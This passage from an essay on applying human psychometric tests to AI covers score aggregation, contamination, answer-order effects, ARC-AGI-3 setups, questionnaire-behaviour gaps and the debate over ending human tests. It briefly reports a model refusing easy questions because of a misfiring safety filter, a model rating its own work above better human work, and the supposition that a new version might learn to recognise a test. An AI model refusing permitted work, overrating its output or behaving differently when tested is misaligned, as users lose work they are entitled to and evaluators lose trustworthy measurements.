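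One of these averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With the scores in the table above, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%. Replacing the zero with one thousandth would give 31%. Both replacements represent practically no long-term storage, but using the larger one roughly doubles the result.

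Fourati argues that a weak component limits the whole mind, as people's working memory can limit their reasoning. That is another assumption about structure, and it needs evidence from AI systems. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no long-term storage, so that weakness didn't limit its mathematics score, though it might well limit its performance in work that lasts for weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores. The total can still track progress if the tasks and weights stay the same. For a practical decision, the weights should reflect what the job requires. A transcription service depends mostly on speech recognition, which is worth four points out of 100, while an assistant that works with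 the same client for months needs the long-term memory storage that GPT-5 lacked.

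## Whether a score carries over to changed questions and other tasks

People expect someone who solved a puzzle to solve it again if the examiner changes a name or shuffles the answer options. They also expect a high scorer to do well at things that aren't on the test, such as schoolwork or a job. Both expectations hold reasonably well for human ability scores. For language models, the evidence is newer and more mixed, and it differs considerably between ability tests and questionnaires about attitudes.

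### Score differences that don't come from the ability

Psychologists use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than the trait they want to measure, such as reading skill in a mathematics test with long, complicated sentences. A score then has three parts:

$$X = T + I + E$$

where $T$ comes from the ability, $I$ from the irrelevant cause and $E$ from noise. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up. If the irrelevant cause affects scores as consistently as the ability does, variances of 60, 30 and 10 give a reliability of $(60 + 30)/100 = .90$, although ability accounts for only 60% of the differences.

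Contamination is one such irrelevant cause. Say a language model saw 8 of 28 puzzles in training and remembers the answers, and that it can solve 60% of puzzles it hasn't seen. It gets $8 + 0.6 \times 20 = 20$ right, but on 28 new puzzles it would get about 17. Testers can avoid this by keeping puzzles secret, as Tracking AI does with one of its tests. They can also change published puzzles and see whether the score falls. A change may make the puzzles harder for everyone, so people should take both versions too. The number that matters is the extra drop:

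$$(\text{AI}_{\text{original}} - \text{AI}_{\text{changed}}) - (\text{people}_{\text{original}} - \text{people}_{\text{changed}})$$

If the language model's score falls from 20 puzzles to 15 and people's score falls from 17 to 16, the model's drop is 4 puzzles larger. Memorised answers would explain the difference, but so would anything else about the change that is harder for a language model than for a person.

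The order of the answer options is another irrelevant feature. A system that always chose the first option would switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" if the tester reversed the scale. When Jung and colleagues reversed the options on their questionnaires, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its answer on only 19% of the items about sexism, and Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism. Both are small, old systems, but most of the larger ones in the study were also inconsistent.

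People aren't fully consistent either, so perfect consistency is the wrong standard for comparing AI systems with them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from an American election survey, in which reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal changed the share by less than one point for an OpenAI system and by about 10.6 points for a Mistral system. On another set of questions, people gave the same answer to differently worded versions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine language models did so every time.

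A new question can also resemble a well-known one. The resemblance helps if the usual method still works but hurts if a small change has made the usual answer wrong. A dispute about this began with one of the first claims that a language model could reason as well as people.

### The reordered alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on most kinds of analogy problem they tried. One kind uses strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for these problems, so the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its training on text.

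Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the familiar alphabet was helping, so they reordered it. If *m* and *s* swap places, for example, the right answer becomes *i j k s*. The test-taker sees the new alphabet with the question, and the rule stays the same. Accuracy fell more for GPT-3 and its successors than for people, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the systems' reasoning was less general than human reasoning.

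Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabets had added a counting task, because the test-taker has to find a letter in an unfamiliar list and count along it. Language models of the time were bad at counting for reasons that had little to do with analogies. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run a program to help with the counting, it solved the changed problems about as well as people did.

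The two sides disagreed more about what the new alphabet had changed than about the scores. The extra drop could come from weak analogical reasoning or from weak counting. A tester can check the counting separately by asking which letter comes next in the new alphabet. If a system answers that correctly and still gets the analogy wrong, counting isn't the explanation. If the system is allowed to use a program, the tester also has to read the program to see whether it only counts letters or also applies the rule.

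The systems in this dispute are long obsolete, so it is not a sound basis for judging current ones. But changing irrelevant details in the questions has become a standard way to test AI.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 18 recent language models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. For example, one is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three variants that require the same skill but rename things, reorder the clauses or alter the picture. The researchers keep about 80% of the questions private to limit contamination.

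Each system answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated a family score, the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, which is 16 right answers out of 16. This is a strict standard. If a system answers a question correctly on five of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is only

$$\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

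The table gives results for the five systems with the highest family scores and for Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth. The last column shows what the family score would be if each try had the system's average chance of failing, independent of the other tries.

| System | Single try | Family score | Family score with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
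| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

The top five systems fell from 96–98% on a single try to an average of 86% on the family score. Some drop is unavoidable when one mistake in 16 is enough to fail. The drop was much smaller than independent mistakes would have caused, because the systems' mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 systems, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a system got wrong on all six tries.

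Rewording didn't make the questions harder on average. For the 12 best systems, consistency on the originals and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points. But in one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 systems failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. Random errors would have fallen on different questions for different systems, so some detail that the reviewers considered irrelevant evidently made this variant harder for AI systems. People answered only the originals, so it is unknown whether the variant is also harder for them.

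The human results also make it risky to call the AI systems less reliable than people. Four people answered each original with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8% of the time. The 12 best systems were all more accurate than this on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the AI systems they used during development had failed it, and a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its original. No one measured how consistently people answer. If a person slipped independently on 9.2% of tries, they would have about a 21% chance of getting 16 right answers in a row. Real slips probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but there is no reason to assume it is near 100%.

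The selection also means that the failure rates don't apply to everyday questions. The kinds of mistakes are more informative. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, for example by miscounting objects that partly hid one another. People were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and logic, and the AI systems showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for the AI systems (rank correlation −.64). The human figures come from a larger set of questions than the AI figures, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

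In 8% of the wrong answers, the system missed the detail that the researchers had changed, and solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. Lewis and Mitchell's worry about familiarity therefore still applies in 2026, though on these questions familiarity causes far fewer mistakes than poor vision does.

Some failures had nothing to do with the ability to count mugs. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, apparently because a safety filter misfired, and the refusals lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering on 2% of tries. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures, which is right for someone who needs a system to answer every time, but they are construct-irrelevant variance if the aim is to find out whether the system can count mugs.

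### Conditions that are fair to people and machines

The format of a test can matter far more than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the games. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July 2026, the company blamed the way the testers had connected the system to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that keeps the system's earlier reasoning available as it plays and another, called compaction, that shortens the history of a long game so that the system can continue. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading system on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

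ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a system carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, called the provider adapter, preserves its reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the system reasons before it acts:

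| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap persisted in the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

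A better rule for comparing AI systems with people than requiring identical conditions, which are impossible, is to remove the obstacles for each test-taker that aren't part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize says the games test exploring, building a model of how a game works, setting goals and planning. A human player remembers their thinking from two moves ago without effort. A system in the standard setup has to decide what to write down and work from its notes, so the setup also tests note-taking. More reasoning effort raised the standard score by 24 points but made almost no difference with the adapter, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra found keeping track of the game harder than the game itself. By this rule, the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. Ability is also the likelier explanation for the score with the adapter, although nobody has shown that the games require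 the same processes in people and machines.

The standard setup is more suitable for ranking AI systems, though, because it treats systems from all companies alike, whereas an adapter depends on features of one company's software. Note-taking is also a useful skill, and someone who wants a system to work on a project for weeks has good reason to ask how well it does with only its own notes. The 70.3% is a sound measurement of playing the games and taking notes together, and it is misleading only when someone presents it as a measurement of playing the games alone.

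The same rule supports Webb and colleagues' decision to let GPT-4 use a program for counting, since counting isn't part of analogical reasoning. It also shows why low and high scores need different checks. A bad format can hide an ability but will rarely produce right answers by itself, so the tester should try other formats after a low score. Contamination does produce right answers, so the tester should check a high score with new questions.

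Success in several formats still wouldn't show how far the skill extends to other tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, praised GPT-6 Astra for working out the games' rules and recording them in symbols. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of this skill "THE key question" and expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

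### Attitude questionnaires and behaviour

IQ scores predict how people do at school and at work because school and work draw on the same abilities as the tests, and psychologists have checked these predictions against later results. Researchers have only begun to collect such data for language models, and most of it concerns attitudes and habits.

Jung and colleagues compared three questionnaires with how language models behaved in tasks people might actually give them. To test for sexism, the researchers had each system write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of the same ages and occupations, then counted stereotyped words. A system scored higher for sexist behaviour if, for example, words about warmth were more common in the women's letters or words about talent were more common in the men's. To test for racism, they had the systems recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities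 to users who said they were black or white, and checked whether the systems sent white users to more prosperous areas. To test morality, they had the systems give advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance.

Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Systems that scored higher on sexism, for instance, tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47). But the scores' correlations with behaviour were only weakly positive or even negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but still filled women's letters with words about warmth and kindness. Larger systems tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire than smaller ones from the same family, but their housing advice favoured white users more.

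One likely reason is that developers train language models to avoid offensive statements. A questionnaire item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers this caution, but a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, the questionnaire measures how well a system recognises a sensitive question.

This comparison included only 16 systems, so a correlation has to be about .5 or stronger to be distinguishable from zero. The measure of sexist behaviour is also flawed, because its published list of words about warmth and relationships includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will contain more words from the list than an otherwise identical letter about a man. The size of this bias depends on how often a system uses pronouns. The measure of behaviour therefore has construct-irrelevant variance of its own, which makes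 the negative result for sexism less convincing but doesn't affect the housing task.

Self-descriptions barely matched people's ratings even when Contreras used items about typical chatbot behaviour, which weakens the more general objection that questionnaires about human attitudes may contain the wrong questions for language models. Unreliable ratings can't explain the poor match. Their reliability ranged from .31 to .62, and the highest possible correlation with a rating is the square root of its reliability, which here is about .55 to .78. The ratings also agreed fairly well with those of three AI judges (an average correlation of .51), so people were picking up real differences between the systems.

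Some behaviour can be measured without a judge. Contreras counted the words in the replies, and the systems that described themselves as wordier hardly wrote more (a correlation of .12). Contreras also asked about the same tendencies using short scenarios with four possible responses, and the systems' order on these was unrelated to their order on the self-descriptions (−.07).

The replies came from only 20 requests, so the systems may have had few chances to show caution or deference. Still, the result agrees with the housing study despite the different questions and newer systems. Neither study supports using a language model's descriptions of itself as evidence of how it will behave.

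AI judges can make such self-descriptions look more accurate than they are. Self-descriptions of responsiveness (how well a system adapts to the user and engages with the request) correlated .53 with ratings from AI judges but only .18 with ratings from people. A researcher using only AI judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

### Ability scores and real work

These findings don't apply to ability tests. A questionnaire relies on the test-taker's description of what it thinks or does, which can be wrong. For example, a language model can call itself fair and still give biased advice. A matrix puzzle requires the test-taker to perform the task, so a model's claims about its ability can't help it solve a new one. The uncertainty with ability tests is whether a system that solves the puzzles can also do very different work.

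Benchmark scores predict one another fairly well, even for benchmarks that imitate professional work, but real work is a harder test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of human work. The tasks require a system to gather background information and use tools, which many benchmarks don't. In October 2026, the best two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average.

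In November, Hong reported results for their successors. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the tasks and the marking hadn't changed since October, Anthropic's model had improved a lot at this work and OpenAI's hadn't improved at all.

Two of the six systems in the November round, both Claude versions, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six reached the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the systems reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Benchmarks with one correct answer per question give these faults little chance to appear.

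Hong and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. Test makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than by human performance. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. And developers sometimes train their systems for a benchmark, which, like contamination, raises the score more than the ability. The first two explanations concern the choice of tasks, so they would apply even if no system had seen a question in advance.

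The two leading systems rank differently on different tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on office work but almost 19 points ahead on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, with a family score of 92% against 74%. These results don't conflict, because *Humanity's First Exam* measures whether a system gets easy things right every time, while the office-work test measures whether it can produce a chart or a research plan that an employer would accept. A score on one test therefore can't replace a score on the other. The two systems are nearly level on the index, so it doesn't predict either gap.

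This is still weak evidence about ability scores in general, because it comes from one employer's tasks and only six systems. With six test-takers, a correlation has to exceed .8 before it is distinguishable from zero, so the sample is too small to estimate how strongly the index predicts work. The index may well separate strong systems from weak ones on Epoch's tasks, as it does on benchmarks, and fail only when systems have similar scores. IQ scores have the same limitation, since a difference of a few points is little help in predicting which of two applicants will do the job better. But psychologists can estimate the likely error for people, because they have job results from many employees. To do the same for AI, researchers would need either benchmark scores and marked work from several dozen systems that aren't closely related, or a way to predict success from what a task demands.

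## The case for ending human tests of AI, and the replies

If human tests say so little about how a language model will behave or work, researchers could simply stop using them on AI. Sühr and colleagues call for this in their position paper, which they first posted in 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test score gets its meaning from a measurement model that researchers have fitted to some population.
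2. For human tests that population is people, and AI systems don't belong to it.
3. Where researchers have checked whether the human measurement model also fits a language model, it hasn't.
4. Without evidence that it fits, nobody should interpret the score as a human trait.

Some critics of human tests conclude that tests made for AI should replace them. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it might pick up vibrations from a motor and display 70 beats a minute. But the comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because we know that a robot arm has no heart and don't yet know whether a language model has something that deserves to be called fluid reasoning.

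Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the position paper. Related work mostly agrees with its criticism of human tests. For example, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cites the paper and states a similar view in its title. Researchers disagree more about how to fix the problem.

### False certification

Sühr and colleagues think that human tests do practical harm, because people may trust an AI system that has passed a professional exam. They mention a Wyoming case in which a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. The case doesn't show that exam results were to blame, since the lawyers may have trusted the system because it wrote convincingly. But it does illustrate a gap in bar exams, which don't need to check whether candidates would invent court cases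 because human lawyers rarely do, even though this is one of the first things a client should want to know about an AI system.

The paper also warns that companies could use talk of human-like traits to shift blame onto their systems. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, Character.ai argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. That defence relied on free-speech law, not a test score, so better tests would probably do little to prevent it.

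### Claims that need no trait

Some scores are meaningful without any theory of a trait. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start with the simplest use of a benchmark, which is to estimate how often a system would be wrong on more items of the same kind. The estimate is the average error on the test:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the system's answer to item $i$ and $y_i$ is the right answer. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimate is sound if the items were not used in the system's training, they are a random sample of the items the claim is about, and there are enough of them.

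A language model that solves 20 of 28 matrix puzzles has an estimated error rate of 29%. With so few puzzles, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 45%. With 1,000 puzzles and the same success rate, it would run from 26% to 31%. These estimates don't require a latent variable or a norm group, and they still allow a comparison with people. Koch and colleagues' applicants solved 60% of their puzzles on average, so a system that reliably solves 71% of the same puzzles under comparable conditions is better at them than the average applicant.

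Sühr and colleagues also describe a kind of measurement model in which the score doesn't stand for a hidden cause. In a *reflective* model, the trait produces the answers, as fluid reasoning is supposed to do. In a *formative* model, the answers make up the score:

$$\eta = \tau + \sum_i \gamma_i y_i + \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the score, the $y_i$ are the results on its parts, the $\gamma_i$ are their weights, $\tau$ is a constant and $\delta$ is noise. A price index works roughly like this, because it combines the prices of many goods without implying that a single force sets them all. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which adds up ten components, makes sense as a formative score even if language models have no general ability. Someone still has to justify the weights.

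The premise that every score depends on a fitted model of a trait is therefore too broad. Sühr and colleagues can concede this at little cost, because they accept leaderboards as a way to compare systems and object only to treating the results as measurements of traits. Hardly anyone gives a language model matrix puzzles out of interest in matrix puzzles. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that broader conclusions need more support, and write the requirement as

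$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measured performance of a set of systems supports an inference only when combined with further assumptions. Inferring fluid reasoning from performance on puzzles requires assumptions that psychologists have tested on people but hardly anyone has tested on AI.

### New kinds of test-takers

Psychologists often give a test to people it wasn't made for. They translate it, check measurement invariance and collect new norms. Sometimes the check succeeds only in part. For example, researchers could compare correlations across the Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, but not averages. Being outside the original population is a reason to run such a check, but it doesn't determine the result.

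Researchers who study animals have even more experience with unfamiliar test-takers. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends their methods for AI and retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems. In 1904, investigators declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, because he was reading people's expressions. Asking a horse human questions was a reasonable way to begin, but Pfungst's control experiments were needed to show how Hans got the answers right.

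Sühr and colleagues have a good reply: checking invariance requires a sample of the new population. Test makers could match the WAIS-5 norm group to a census, but no census of language models exists, and it isn't clear what one would count. Test makers also have good reason to expect a test to work in another country before they check it, because people there have the same kind of brain as the original norm group. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect it to work on a language model. The check would therefore be difficult and might well fail, but this doesn't prove that it would.

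### Which tests have failed

The failed checks come mostly from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. Sühr and colleagues' own demonstration uses a personality item whose loading was much lower for GPT-4 than for people. These results provide little evidence about ability tests, which don't rely on self-description.

*MindShift* (2025) disputes the negative verdict even for questionnaires, arguing that small, recent language models can show "reliable and valid psychometric properties" if researchers use suitable methods. But a questionnaire can give consistent and useful results for language models without putting them on the same scale as people, which would also require measurement invariance.

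The evidence on ability tests is thinner, though some of it points the same way. Mitchell's group gave three AI systems, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that show a few grids changing according to a rule, which the test-taker must apply to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the AI systems. In the remaining cases, the systems gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea.

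If a person and an AI system each solved 80 puzzles, the person would have stated the intended rule for about 72 of them and the system for about 56, so the same score would be weaker evidence of the intended reasoning in the system. However, the rule that a person or an AI system states isn't always the one that produced the answer. Also, o3 is now an old system.

Sühr and colleagues think that whoever interprets a score as a trait has to provide the evidence, so a missing check counts against the interpretation almost as much as a failed one. Their argument therefore doesn't require every test to have failed. The rule is fair, but it doesn't support a general ban on ability tests, which are mostly unchecked.

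### A ban or better checks

If nobody has validated a score, the obvious remedy is to validate it or stop making claims from it. Jung and colleagues conclude from their own negative results that human tests can't be applied to language models "without adaptation". Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, had already proposed adapting some human tests and building new ones where necessary. For example, emotional intelligence in people includes awareness of one's own emotions, but Wang and colleagues would drop that part for AI and test whether a system recognises and responds to the emotions of others.

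A literal ban would also prevent the research that could justify or refute it. Sühr and colleagues learned that the personality item works differently in GPT-4 by giving the model a human personality test 100 times. The body of their paper is milder than its title. It objects to applying human constructs to AI without substantial evidence, which leaves room for human tests that pass the checks.

The case for ending human tests of AI altogether still has some merit. Researchers who keep using them would have to repeat the validation for each test and probably for each generation of AI systems. Warnings about validity also rarely reach as many people as the scores do. GPT-5.6's score of 136, for example, led to a headline comparing it with 99% of humans. A rule against human tests is also easier to follow than one that permits them under five conditions.

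This is a good argument against publishing personality profiles and IQ figures for AI systems, but not against reporting how many puzzles they solve.

### Tests made for AI

One problem with the proposed replacement is that a test made for AI isn't automatically valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that computer scientists mostly don't define what their benchmarks measure or provide evidence that the benchmarks measure it. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical benchmark, IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because systems that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. All of them might instead reflect how much computation went into training the systems.

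Researchers also haven't agreed on what the new tests should measure. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where participants walked to different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. There was almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" for AI or whether AI systems have it at all. Olawale Salaudeen, a co-author of the position paper, helped to organise the workshop. Some of the organisers have begun a shared dictionary of AI traits, the AI Construct Lexis.

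A new test would also need a population to calibrate it on, and Sühr and colleagues admit that they don't know what the population of language models is. Many public models are near-copies, and some are specialised, for example for writing code. Developers also differ in how much they train their systems on material that resembles a given benchmark. Sühr and colleagues therefore warn that researchers can't assume measurement invariance even between two language models. This objection, which they raise against human tests, also applies to AI-specific tests.

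It is even unclear whether the test-taker is the language model or the whole product, so a test maker has to decide. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), results that researchers get from a language model through a programming interface may not hold for the chatbot that the public uses.

The speed at which AI systems are replaced makes validation harder. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory distinct from short-term memory, and Sühr and colleagues cite studies up to 1999 that gradually established this. OpenAI's leading system went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026. By the time researchers had validated a construct on one generation of AI systems, few people would still be using those systems. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the field may need methods that stay valid without a fixed population,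 but don't say what these would be.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a partial solution. Each version of an AI system would get a profile, called a Machine Mindprint, instead of a single score. The profile would cover tendencies such as giving in to a user who is confidently wrong, and testers would keep monitoring the system for changes. This would stop people from applying an old result to a new version. But if the new version gave in less often, researchers could not conclude that the tendency had weakened unless they showed that the questions still measured it. The new version might have learned to recognise the test.

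In *When Intelligence Left the Test* (2026), the psychometrician John Rust argues that traditional tests assume an ability exists before the test and stays the same during it, so testers treat the effects of question order as noise. If an AI system's performance depends on how a conversation develops, a test with a fixed list of questions may miss much of what matters, whether made for people or for AI.

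### Rankings without traits

Benchmarks may not need to measure a trait to be useful. Moritz Hardt, whose view Sühr and colleagues discuss, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet image-recognition test, for example, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems hardly changed. Other researchers built ImageNot, a collection of messy web data as unlike ImageNet as possible. They trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

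Hardt himself doesn't think that this stability extends to today's language models, because developers train them on different data. He compares the problem to choosing between a better student and a worse one who prepared more for the exam. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much preparation matters. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of systems that two benchmarks put in the same order is

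$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

The average $\tau$ was .52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Benchmarks on the same subject didn't agree much more, with a $\tau$ of .55 for mathematics. The researchers then trained every language model on the same practice material for each benchmark before testing it. The average $\tau$ rose to .76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

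This is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement, at least among the small language models in the study (up to 14 billion parameters). But the method ranks systems by what they can do after extra training, while most users want to know how a product performs as it is. It also needs practice material, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets similar agreement without any. No version of the method works for comparisons with people, because nobody can give a person and a language model the same preparation.

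After equal preparation, a single component explained 86% of the variation in scores. Hardt's approach thus produces something that looks like a general factor, which Zhang and colleagues call "model potential". They can use it to predict rankings without deciding whether it is intelligence.

Rankings that combine many benchmarks have another weakness, which Hardt explains with voting theory. Suppose that testers rank systems by their average position on three benchmarks. At first they test only A and B, and then they add two weaker systems, C and D:

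| Benchmark | Order of two systems | Order of four systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

With two systems, A leads with an average position of 1.33 to B's 1.67. With four, A's average position worsens to 2 and B leads, although neither A nor B has changed any answers. Averaging the scores instead of the positions avoids this, but gives more influence to benchmarks on which scores vary widely.

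### Comparisons that employers and governments need

A hospital can't learn from a ranking whether the best available system is good enough. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes a benchmark that shows developers which direction is better from one that certifies that a system is ready for use. Regulators often can't try a product on a small scale and see what happens, as a company can, so they need stronger evidence in advance. That evidence comes from developers, who have a strong incentive to train their systems for whatever test the rules specify.

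Such decisions often depend on a comparison with people. If an AI system correctly answers 60% of questions about handling a dangerous virus, a government needs to know whether a novice would score 10% or 70%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological risk tests, therefore asks developers to give human results or explain why these would be inappropriate or infeasible. It also asks them to state how many people took part and how the human test differed from the AI test.

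A good human test comes with fixed instructions and data from a large, well-described sample. Benchmarks made for AI often lack this information. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. It would be wasteful to discard the data from human tests before their replacements have anything similar.

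But most of these decisions require data on how well people do a task, not a measurement of a human trait. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, which a ministry could do with its own briefing papers. Human performance also isn't always the right standard. An article in *Science*, which CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises, questions whether progress in AI should be measured by its ability to imitate, match or replace people.

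Testing the task itself works only if the employer knows the task in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that a general medical assistant will meet situations that nobody thought to test, so hospitals need to predict its performance from broader abilities. Researchers could measure those abilities by adapting human tests or developing new constructs for AI. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues take a third approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using shared scales based on what tasks demand.

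## Scales defined by what a task demands

A demand scale assigns levels to mental tasks based on what each task requires, regardless of who attempts it, just as a high-jump bar is at the same height for a child, an athlete or a robot. By contrast, an IQ score depends on a norm group, and a difficulty estimate based on test answers depends on who gave them. If researchers could fix the levels in advance, they could place people and AI systems on one scale without using either group as the standard for the other.

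### The universal test of 2010

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed such a scale in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted a test that would work for any person, animal or machine and give a score whenever the tester stopped it. The tasks are small artificial worlds in which the test-taker acts, sees what happens and receives rewards or penalties. The difficulty of a world is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, with an allowance for how long that program runs, so difficulty is defined without reference to people. The test starts with simple worlds and moves to more complex ones as long as the test-taker does well.

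Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested a simplified version in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). People and a computer program moved between connected cells and had to learn where rewards would appear. The program scored close to the people. It used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

The trial showed that people and machines can take the same test and get scores in the same units, but their similar scores don't show that a table of payoffs is about as intelligent as a person. The worlds were small enough for a table to cover, and people could make little use of what they know about language, objects or one another. As with the 960-line program that got an average IQ score, the tasks happened to suit the machine. A formula for difficulty removes the need for a norm group, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks require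 the ability the tester wants to measure.

### Eighteen scales for one question

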